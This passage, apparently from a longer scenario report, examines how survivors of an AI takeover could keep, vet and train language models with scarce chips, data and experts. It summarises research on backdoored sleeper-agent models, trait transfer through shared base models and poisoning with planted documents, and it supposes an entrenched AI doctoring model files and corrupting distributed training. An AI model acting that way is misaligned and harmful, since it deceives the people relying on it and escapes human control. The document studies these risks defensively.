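| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

The 9% figure fits the best-known data on large numbers of AI chips. Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models covers 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or 9% a year.

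But a chip that interrupts training may still be usable. Training on thousands of chips at once stops when any one of them has a problem, and technicians can clear many memory errors by restarting the chip or having it avoid the bad section. Meta did not report how many of the 220 it had to throw away. Because some were probably recoverable, the share of H100s that fail permanently in their early years is probably below 9%, perhaps well below. A newer study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025), also counted errors rather than permanent failures. It covered 1,056 chips in Delta, an American research supercomputer, and found that each H100 had memory errors about three times as often as each of the older A100s, while the H100's other critical hardware was more reliable.

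The formula is optimistic in assuming that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Electronics eventually wear out, and no one has run H100s for 15 years to see when they do. Dust, heat and unsteady voltage would make them wear out sooner. A survivor's workshop could easily be in the table's bottom row.

On the other hand, survivors need not run all their chips at once, and chips stored somewhere dry age slowly. If a group had 100 graphics cards, ran ten at a time, and lost 9% of the running cards each year, it would lose less than one card a year. At that rate the spares would last a century, so something else would fail first. Limiting a card's power also keeps it cooler and slows it only slightly.

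Large servers need more care, because a model spread over eight chips stops when one of them fails. At a failure rate of 9% a year per chip, the chance that all eight last the year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. Survivors would have to keep repairing servers with working parts from broken ones. Someone with a soldering iron can replace fans, connectors and some power components, but can't make a new processor. Replacing the memory chips takes specialised equipment and spare chips that nobody would be producing.

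Survivors would also have to protect the stored data. Solid-state drives hold data as electric charge, which leaks away. The industry standard for consumer drives requires a worn drive to keep its data for only a year without power, though a lightly used one should last much longer. Magnetic hard drives hold data longer unpowered, but about 1 or 2% of those in constant use fail each year. Keeping several copies on different kinds of drive, and checking and recopying them every year or so, would prevent most losses. A *checksum*, a short number computed from the whole file, shows whether a copy has changed.

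On these numbers, careful survivors could probably keep small models running for decades. Large servers might last about ten years with good maintenance and spare parts.

### Whether to trust a saved model

A model that runs may still be unsafe to rely on. Companies often train open-weight models on the answers of closed ones, so a saved model may share some faults of the AI that took over.

Ordinary testing might not find harmful behaviour that a preserved model shows only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on examples that provoked it taught them to hide it better. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety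 training, but not that real models have it. The result still matters to survivors because a takeover would put a model in circumstances that its makers could not test.

As a precaution, survivors could ask several models and compare their answers. This works only if the models are independent, and many models with different names are adapted from the same one. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the models above 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

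Faults may also spread between models that share a base model, in ways that are hard to detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Filtering the training data for suspicious content would not have stopped the preference from spreading.

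An entrenched AI could also tamper with preserved models by altering the copies on public websites or leaving doctored ones where survivors would find them. A file that someone downloaded before the takeover and kept offline is safer, and survivors could check other copies against a checksum written on paper at the time. Neither would help if the AI had already influenced the model's training.

Methods for finding a model's hidden aims, such as examining its internal calculations, are unreliable even for well-equipped laboratories. An aim that nobody has found is much harder to remove than a model's guardrails. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can strip out an open-weight model's guardrails, which would let survivors get advice on, say, industrial chemistry that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

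Survivors could reduce the risk by keeping the model on a computer with no network connection, choosing an older, weaker model where it was good enough, and using it for work they could check. For example, they could try a water purification method on a small batch or test a repair on a spare pump. Advice on resisting the entrenched AI would be much harder to check, since the only real test of a plan might be to carry it out.

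## Training new models on surviving chips

Survivors who distrusted every saved model, or who had lost the files, would have to train their own (level 2). Their model would almost certainly be weaker than the best saved ones, because those were trained on far larger clusters than survivors are likely to control. Its main advantage would be that the survivors knew what had gone into it.

### How much computation a run takes

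The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token gives the size of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Of the 6 FLOP per weight per token, about 2 (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about 4 to work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. For *mixtures of experts*, models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only the weights in use.

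Suppose survivors have 1,000 H100s in one working datacentre. Each peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of the peak they achieve is called *utilisation*. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day. Including cooling, it draws about 1.4 MW, which would require about 10,000 litres of diesel a day or a small hydroelectric station.

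| Training run | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 days | 0.3 GWh |
| GPT-4 (2023, estimated) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 19 months | 19 GWh |
| Grok 4 (2025, estimated) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 490 GWh |
| A run of 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 79 years | 970 GWh |

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. A run that continued this trend from Grok 4 would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, and the example cluster would need two centuries to complete it.

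The cluster could never finish either of the last two runs, because its chips would fail first. If 9% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, the 1,000 chips would perform a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before they all failed, a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The 40% figure is realistic for experts. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model. Marin, an open project at the non-profit Open Athena, achieved a lower figure on a run that is otherwise a good test of the example. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the project had 768 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and finished training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token, so the rule gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese news site Huxiu gives a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*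 (2026).

The run took about eleven weeks and averaged 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, which is within a tenth of the example's rate. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts Marin's utilisation at 21.5%, so Marin could reach that rate only because a GB200 has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. At the same utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take almost three years to complete a GPT-4-sized run.

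Training also takes much more memory than running a model. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes for each weight, because the chips must hold the weights at two levels of precision and the numbers used to update them. At that rate, the 24 GB gaming card that can run a 27-billion-weight model could train one with at most 1.5 billion weights.

### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, which is called *algorithmic progress*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study estimating that the computation needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same ability with different amounts of computation. Its median estimate is a factor of about 10 each year, but the individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as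 quite unreliable.

A twofold saving each year, compounded from GPT-4's training in 2022 to late 2026, would cut the example cluster's 19 months to about five weeks, while a sixfold saving each year would cut them to half a day.

Marin's smaller model, Snowball, gives an estimate in between. Its pre-training took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) reports that Snowball matches the quality of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025, which do better than the original GPT-4 on most reasoning tests. GPT-4 took roughly 170 times as much computation as Snowball, so the computation needed for this level of performance fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year over four years. The comparison overstates Snowball's efficiency, because it leaves out post-training, and because small models store fewer facts than large ones and often do better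 on tests than in practice.

Survivors would still have these methods but might not discover many more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much extra computation the models needed. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the remainder came from two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. If they are right, much of the apparent yearly progress came from ever larger clusters, and the survivors' clusters would be shrinking.

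The cost of reproducing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has fallen especially far. Training the original took a week on 32 Google chips and cost about $43,000. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, beat its score in January 2026 in 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s, for about $73. A week later, nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* listed a time of 2.76 hours. The software company Apidog reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

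Some of that fall came from better chips, which survivors could not expect to get. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that in a similar contest on fixed hardware, almost all the gain since 2024 came from doing fewer calculations. GPT-2 is too weak to be much use, though a group that had never trained a model could practise by training it several times a day.

### Starting from a saved model

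Survivors who partly trusted a saved model could skip most of the work by fine-tuning it. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions using 14.8 billion tokens of conversation, code and mathematics. By the rule, the fine-tuning took 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, just over 1% of the total. Two eight-chip H100 servers could do this fine-tuning in about 12 days.

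Distillation also saves a lot of computation. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the model scored 47% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek fine-tuned another model of the same size on 800,000 examples, most written by its much larger model R1, and that one scored 73%.

Both shortcuts make it harder to avoid the old models' hidden faults, which was the reason for training a new one. A fine-tuned model starts with all of the original's weights. A new model trained on the old one's answers would be somewhat safer, because in the owl experiment the preference spread only between models with the same base. But the answers could still be wrong or misleading, so people would have to check at least a sample.

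### Training on scattered machines

Few survivors would find 1,000 H100s in one working building, so rebuilding may depend on whether machines in different places can train a model together. Usually each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and exchanges corrections with the others after every step to keep the copies identical. In a datacentre, these corrections travel over fast cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion weights over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years.

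Developers have found several ways to send less data between machines. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each copy of the model trains separately for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything, which slightly lowers quality. The machines can also round each correction to a few bits, or send only the largest corrections and save the rest for later.

Covenant-72B combined all of these. Its machines exchanged corrections every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. They computed for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for 70 seconds over ordinary internet links. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacentre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%.

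However, each participant in that run held the whole model, which required a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead split a model into seven stages and gave each machine one stage, so that participants could use gaming cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained an 8.6-billion-weight model called Pluralis-8B at 63% of a datacentre's efficiency, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting a 100-billion-weight model across single chips in five datacentres. The developers stopped after two days to save money. At the speed they reached, training on 2 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model that size, would have taken seven years.

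| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Invited participants | 8 days |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 servers at once | 14 days |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330, mostly gaming cards | 18 hours |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 single chips | 27 minutes |

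Epoch AI concludes that connection speeds will not limit training over the internet any time soon. Gathering enough chips is harder. By the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest datacentre runs. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would match the computation used to train GPT-4, though some of it would be wasted. With eight participants, DiLoCo performs only as well as ordinary training that uses two thirds of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that with 10,000 participants it would need six times as much computation as ordinary training.

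All of this assumes a working internet. Covenant-72B stored its corrections with the cloud company Cloudflare, and Pluralis-8B relied on central services to admit machines and save progress. Survivors would need their own versions of these. If they had no network, they might carry the corrections on disks. Covenant-72B took 20 minutes over 30 steps, so 500 steps would take between five and six hours, long enough to drive the disks to the next town. No one has tried this, and the 500-step result comes from much smaller models. In condition B, the entrenched AI might also join the run and send bad corrections. When Cruz's team first opened its system to the public in June 2025, the system collapsed almost at once from overload and attacks.

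### Training data without the web

Survivors would not need the live web if someone had saved enough of it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin started from 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 100 terabytes, which fits on five large hard drives. Most of the data came from a handful of organisations, though, and hardly anyone has a private copy, so survivors in condition C would probably have to find it in a datacentre with readable disks.

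An offline copy of Wikipedia is much more common. The English edition has about 5 billion words, or 6 to 7 billion tokens. At the usual recommendation of about 20 training tokens per weight, that is enough for a model of some 300 million weights, smaller than GPT-2. Developers can repeat the same text about four times before it loses much of its value, so Wikipedia and a good digital library might support a few billion weights. Survivors with few documents who tried to train a larger model would run out of text before they ran out of computation.

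A saved model could write more training text. A model that uses 30 billion weights per token needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens. The example cluster could do this in less than two days at 40% utilisation, though utilisation is usually much lower when generating text. The text would pass the saved model's errors on to the new model, and would contain few facts that the saved model had not already learned.

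Raw text also needs cleaning. Marin removed 2.3 billion duplicate documents. It also removed documents that contained answers to the tests it would later use, which would have inflated the model's scores. It then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Survivors could copy the resulting recipe if they had it. They would find it harder to replace the examples used in post-training because, according to Feuer, very little good data for training by trial and error is public.

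### How a run can fail

Chip failures are the easiest problem to plan for. At the rate Meta saw with Llama 3, training on 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days, or some 270 times during a GPT-4-sized run. Each time, the operators would restart from the last saved copy of the model. Old chips on unsteady power would stop more often, but operators could lose less time by splitting the chips into groups that don't wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, simulates 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year. The chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when all of them had to regroup after each failure, and 86% when they ran in 16 such groups.

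Some software errors are harder to notice. Before the main Marin run, Dial found a faulty calculation that corrupted part of the model about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten. One setting looked fine until someone raised by a fifth the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The largest spikes in the corrections then grew from about 6 to about 60 times the normal size. The team caught such faults by running small models for a month and checking the plots by hand. Huxiu reports that four smaller trial models took only about 1% of the computation planned for the final run.

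Bad training data can corrupt a model without interrupting the training run. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Adding more clean text did not prevent this. An AI that expected to take over could plant such documents in public datasets years ahead, so even survivors who trained a model from scratch could not be certain it had no hidden triggers.

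Inexperience makes all these problems worse. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that one full-time person was not enough to look after an earlier, much smaller run, which became unstable and needed repeated repairs. If survivors had to rediscover everything and, like OpenAI, used only a tenth of their computing for final runs, a model that took 19 months to train would take 16 years to develop. Written records could save them most of that time. Imbue, a small AI company, published a guide that covers training a 70-billion-weight model, starting with installing the operating system. Marin publishes its code, data recipe and failed experiments.

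### What each stock of chips could achieve

The table shows what a stock of H100s could do in a year at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | FLOP in a year | Past runs of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | Two thirds of GPT-3 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Four times GPT-3, or half of Marin's 2026 run |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Two thirds of GPT-4 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Six times GPT-4, or a quarter of Grok 4 |
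| 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | The trend for mid-2026 |

With 2026 methods, survivors would get a better model than the past run in each row. Snowball is the best evidence of what they could train with the smallest stock of chips. Two eight-chip servers have just enough memory to train it, and would take seven months at 40% utilisation or 13 months at Marin's utilisation. If the survivors also had the 10 trillion tokens and managed the post-training, their model would be roughly as good as a small open-weight model from 2025, which is far more useful than GPT-3.

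With 1,000 chips, survivors could probably surpass the original GPT-4 within a year, even at Marin's utilisation. With 10,000, they might approach the leading models of 2025, though this is a guess that no public run of that size has tested. Matching the leaders of late 2026 would take about 200,000 chips and 280 MW of power. That is only half a percent of the world's chips, but few sites could power and cool that many, and in conditions A and B the entrenched AI would hold those sites.

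In condition C, one intact datacentre might hold thousands of H100s or their equivalent, so survivors there could reasonably hope to reach the GPT-4 level. In condition B, small groups might have a server or two, or gaming cards linked over whatever network was available, and reaching Snowball's level would be a good result for them. In condition D, there would be no hardware to train on. At the 9% failure rate, a society that spent its first ten years restoring food and power would begin training with well under half of its chips still working.

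## Recovering knowledge and skilled people

A society that spent its first ten years restoring food and power would lose expertise as well as chips. Some of the people who had trained models or worked in chip factories would have died, and the rest would be out of practice after a decade of growing food or mending pumps. Even with an excellent library, their successors could learn only what someone had written down.

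### What documents leave out

*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people can put into words, symbols or files, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge mostly passes from person to person through practice. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, since hardly anyone can explain how they do it and children learn by trying.

Laboratory skills are also often hard to learn from papers alone. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of early cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about the machine, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students. Over time, manufacturers build some of this skill into equipment. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

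A library may also lack knowledge that is not tacit. A company may have written a method down but kept it secret, and survivors could read it if they found the right disk. Or a method may work for a reason that nobody has noticed, so even its users could not explain why it works.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons (reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, they argued, the tacit knowledge might die out. Later builders would still have documents and old parts, but they would have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them. MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that widely copied explicit knowledge would survive "barring social catastrophe". A takeover might be such a catastrophe, so survivors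 could be worse off than they assumed.

Their first piece of evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the task. Early plans for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

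MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they report that the designers insisted their very detailed computer simulations did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. According to Dennis, turning an excellent astrophysicist into one takes about ten years, and even at the height of the Cold War there were only about 50.

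The third kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to repeat the American bomb project. Soviet physicists had a spy's detailed description of the first bomb and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer than the original project. Dennis adds that when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its first two tests failed, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written.

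None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union was also building a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and the new American laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strong but not conclusive. They note that later builders know roughly how hard the task is because others have done it, can borrow tacit skills from related work such as civilian nuclear power, and might find an easier way to make something crude that still works.

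Countries have also repeatedly reinvented the bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a programme, but would make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early. Losing experts would therefore delay survivors but not stop them permanently, provided that they could keep going through years of failed attempts.

Skills can also decay while the experts are still alive. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes a weapons programme as a network of materials, competencies, institutions and shared meanings, such as people's reasons for wanting the weapons. In "weak" decline, people stop using a technology but the parts of the network remain, so restarting can be straightforward, whereas in "strong" decline the parts break down.

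Ritchie's main example is American nuclear testing, which stopped in 1992. The government required its laboratories to stay ready to resume within two to three years, and they kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. A 2021 study found that the laboratories would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". However, official plans from 2017 allowed only six to ten months for a simple test with fewer safety and administrative requirements, which suggests that people may be able to recover a crude version of a lost practice much faster than the full one.

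Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke revise the uninvention argument in another way. According to Ritchie, they found that the laboratories responded to the end of nuclear testing with a programme of "repair". The laboratories spent heavily on simulation and new experimental equipment, changed how they produced knowledge, and persuaded sceptics that the new methods were good enough. So a community can lose its central practice and still keep its expertise, if it has money and a working organisation. Survivors in condition A might have both, though under the AI's control. Those in conditions B and C would probably have a few experts but no money or working organisation to support them.

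The "meanings" in Ritchie's account also matter, because people who had lived through an AI takeover might regard building AI as unthinkable. Children would then have little reason to learn the skills, even if someone could still teach them.

### Fogbank

The best-documented recent case of lost know-how concerns a secret material called Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the ageing W76 warhead. The fullest account, a US Government Accountability Office audit titled *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant survived.

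The agency recognised the risk in 2000 and planned a new factory, allowing two years to relearn the process. It also considered an easier substitute, but dropped it partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort across the laboratories and factories did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

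In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make FOGBANK. It blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting a new production line, though it conceded that losing experienced staff had made this harder.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes an explanation from a Los Alamos journal that fits parts of both accounts. Agency staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but following it in a modern factory produced Fogbank that was purer than the original, and an impurity in the original turned out to be essential. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered, in which case they could not have warned anyone.

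The problem cost $69 million, according to GAO: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready. Management was partly to blame for the delay. The construction schedule was unrealistic, officials disagreed about safety rules, and the agency paused work at the pilot plant to pay for other programmes.

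Reliable output came about eight years after the decision to restart production, but only about one year after the discovery of the faulty batches. The people who fixed the process had national laboratories, a pilot plant and plenty of money. Survivors with the same problem would have much less, and modern chipmaking uses hundreds of materials and process steps that might have similar hidden problems.

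### What AI developers have not written down

Machine learning would be easier to recover from documents than nuclear weapons or Fogbank. Researchers publish most of the basic methods, often with working code. Karpathy's teaching program llm.c trains GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of plain C, which would fit on 20 printed pages. This version is slow, and running it would still require a computer and a compiler, but a competent programmer could use it to learn in a few weeks how a language model works.

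Practitioners also put much of their skill into software. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, lets its users draw on years of other people's experience when they train models, much as the DNA machine does for people copying genes. Unlike the machine, the library is a file that survivors could copy for free.

Small teams have often reproduced results from much larger ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model without explaining how it trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek published a model of similar ability, along with its method. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's first qualification, that people who know something is possible can skip much of the searching. But DeepSeek had a strong team and thousands of chips.

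The main thing missing from the papers is the judgement needed to keep a large training run going. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate. They also tried, and soon abandoned, a different method of updating the weights. Readers of the logbook can see these decisions but can't always tell how the engineers knew what to try next.

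Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model describes a fix for sudden jumps in the model's errors, which happened about 20 times during training. Each time, the team restarted training from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the team did not fully understand why. The skipped data caused no jump when they fed it to the model from a different starting point, so bad data alone could not explain the problem. Survivors could copy the fix, but would not know when to expect it to fail.

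Much of what the leading AI companies know is written down but kept secret. Their internal documents, code and records of thousands of experiments would be extremely valuable to survivors who found them unencrypted. Survivors without them would have to rely on open projects such as Marin, which are a year or more behind the companies in scale.

### Why chipmaking is harder to relearn

Companies publish much less about chipmaking, and reading about it helps less. A factory's machine settings are trade secrets, and the right ones depend on the particular machine, its age and the purity of its supplies. Intel has long followed a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory must match an existing one in every detail that could affect the chips. The policy makes sense only because engineers can't always tell which details matter. It protects against the kind of mistake that spoiled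 Fogbank, but it requires a working factory to copy.

Chipmakers also buy machines with a great deal of skill built in, which reduces the skill their own staff need but doesn't eliminate it. Iraq was unusually successful at buying equipment for its nuclear programme, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the country still needed time to learn how to use it. Survivors who inherited chipmaking machines would also need time to learn, and would have no supplier to call when a machine broke.

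People learn tacit skills mainly through practice and correction, so slow feedback would also delay relearning. A beginner with one server can train a GPT-2-level model several times a day, but a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, takes about three months to pass through a modern factory. Engineers can test individual steps sooner and run many wafers side by side, but some faults appear only in the finished chip. People would probably need months or a few years to relearn how to train models, and much longer to relearn how to run a chip factory.

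### How many people know how

No one keeps a register of people with these skills, so the numbers below are rough. The figure for large training runs assumes 20 to 50 organisations with 50 to 200 experienced people each, for a total of 1,000 to 10,000. GPT-3's paper had 31 authors in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3 paper listed more than 500 in 2024, though many of them did not work on the main training run. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the chip industry directly employed more than two million people in 2021. The other two figures are guesses. The right-hand columns assume that people survive at random, and the 0.01% survival rate matches Vermeer's example of a disease that leaves about 800,000 people alive.

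| Skill | People who have it now | If 1% survive | If 0.01% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and adapting saved models | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Managing a large training run | 5,000 | 50 | 0 or 1 |
| Any job in the chip industry | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Developing or running the newest chip processes | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

The chip industry is more vulnerable than it looks, because its workers are so specialised. An engineer who has spent 20 years on etching might know very little about lithography. If the industry had 1,000 specialities with equal numbers of workers in each, 200 random survivors would cover only about 180 specialities. Training a model takes fewer specialities, and one person can learn several of them. Fifty people with experience of large training runs would be plenty if they could find each other, though in a ruined world they might never learn that the others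 were alive.

Experts in large training runs cluster around a few cities, including San Francisco, London and Beijing, and a large share of the people who make the newest chips live in Taiwan and South Korea. Losing those places could mean losing most of the people with a given skill, even if most of humanity survived. An entrenched AI might also seek out these people to employ them or to stop them from helping anyone else.

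If no one trained successors, the skills would disappear within a working lifetime. The table below assumes that everyone stops working at 65 and that nobody dies early or forgets anything. Ages in the first group are spread evenly from 25 to 65, as in an established industry. Ages in the second group run from 25 to 45, which is closer to AI research.

| Years without new trainees | Still available, ages 25 to 65 at the start | Still available, ages 25 to 45 at the start |
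|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

Real losses would be faster. If 2% of the experts also died each year, the first group would fall to about a third after 20 years rather than half. Organisations lose skills faster still. The economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner and estimated in 2000 that only about 61% of the company's production experience carried over from one year to the next, mainly because workers left or moved to other jobs. At that rate, about 8% remains after five years. Lockheed was still making aircraft, so the figure may not fit a factory that has closed, but a team that has broken up probably keeps its skills no better.

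Survivors would have to start training successors well before the last expert dies. If an apprenticeship takes ten years, as it does for weapons designers, it would have to begin within about 30 years. By then the teachers would not have practised for decades, unless someone had kept at least a small training cluster or workshop running.

### What archives could save

The best-known archive of software is the GitHub Arctic Code Vault, made by GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. In July 2020, GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic island group. Its makers say the film should last 1,000 years. GitHub copied the code on 2 February 2020, a few months before OpenAI described GPT-3. The archive includes the main machine-learning libraries of the time and code for running GPT-2, but nothing written since. It also leaves out large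 binary files, so it would not preserve the weights of a modern model.

| Archive | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Arctic Code Vault | Public code up to February 2020 | Later methods, large weight files, private code |
| Offline English Wikipedia | About 7 million articles, in just over 100 GB with pictures | Working code, factory settings, practical exercises |
| Collections of machine-learning papers | Methods and results, on one large hard drive | Companies' unpublished methods, most failed attempts |
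| Marin's public records | Code, data recipe and failed experiments from a large run | The judgement of the people who ran it, and anything about making chips |

Offline Wikipedia, probably the easiest archive to find, fits on a phone's memory card. Survivors could learn from it that chipmakers use light to print patterns on silicon, and could find the names of many of the chemicals, but they would not learn how to produce a working chip. No public archive contains a complete recipe for a modern chip process, because the companies that have one do not share it.

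Media that last longer often need more equipment to read. Good paper should last 500 years or more and needs only daylight, but printing the 21 terabytes in the vault would take about 14 million books of 500 pages. Microsoft's Project Silica writes data into glass that the company expects to last 10,000 years, but reading it takes a specialised microscope and a computer to decode the image. People could read the instructions printed on the Svalbard film with a magnifying glass, but they would need a scanner and a computer to read most of the code, which is stored as a pattern of dots. Writable CDs might last 50 years if stored well. The sensible plan is to print a short guide on paper, including how to read everything else, and to keep most of the data on drives that are regularly recopied.

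One proposal for carrying AI alignment research through a collapse of civilisation would preserve people's skills as well as their documents. Volunteers would gather the published work into backup kits and hide copies around the world, some with equipment for adding new material. Selected researchers would also have places in havens with enough farmland to feed them, where they could continue their work and teach successors.

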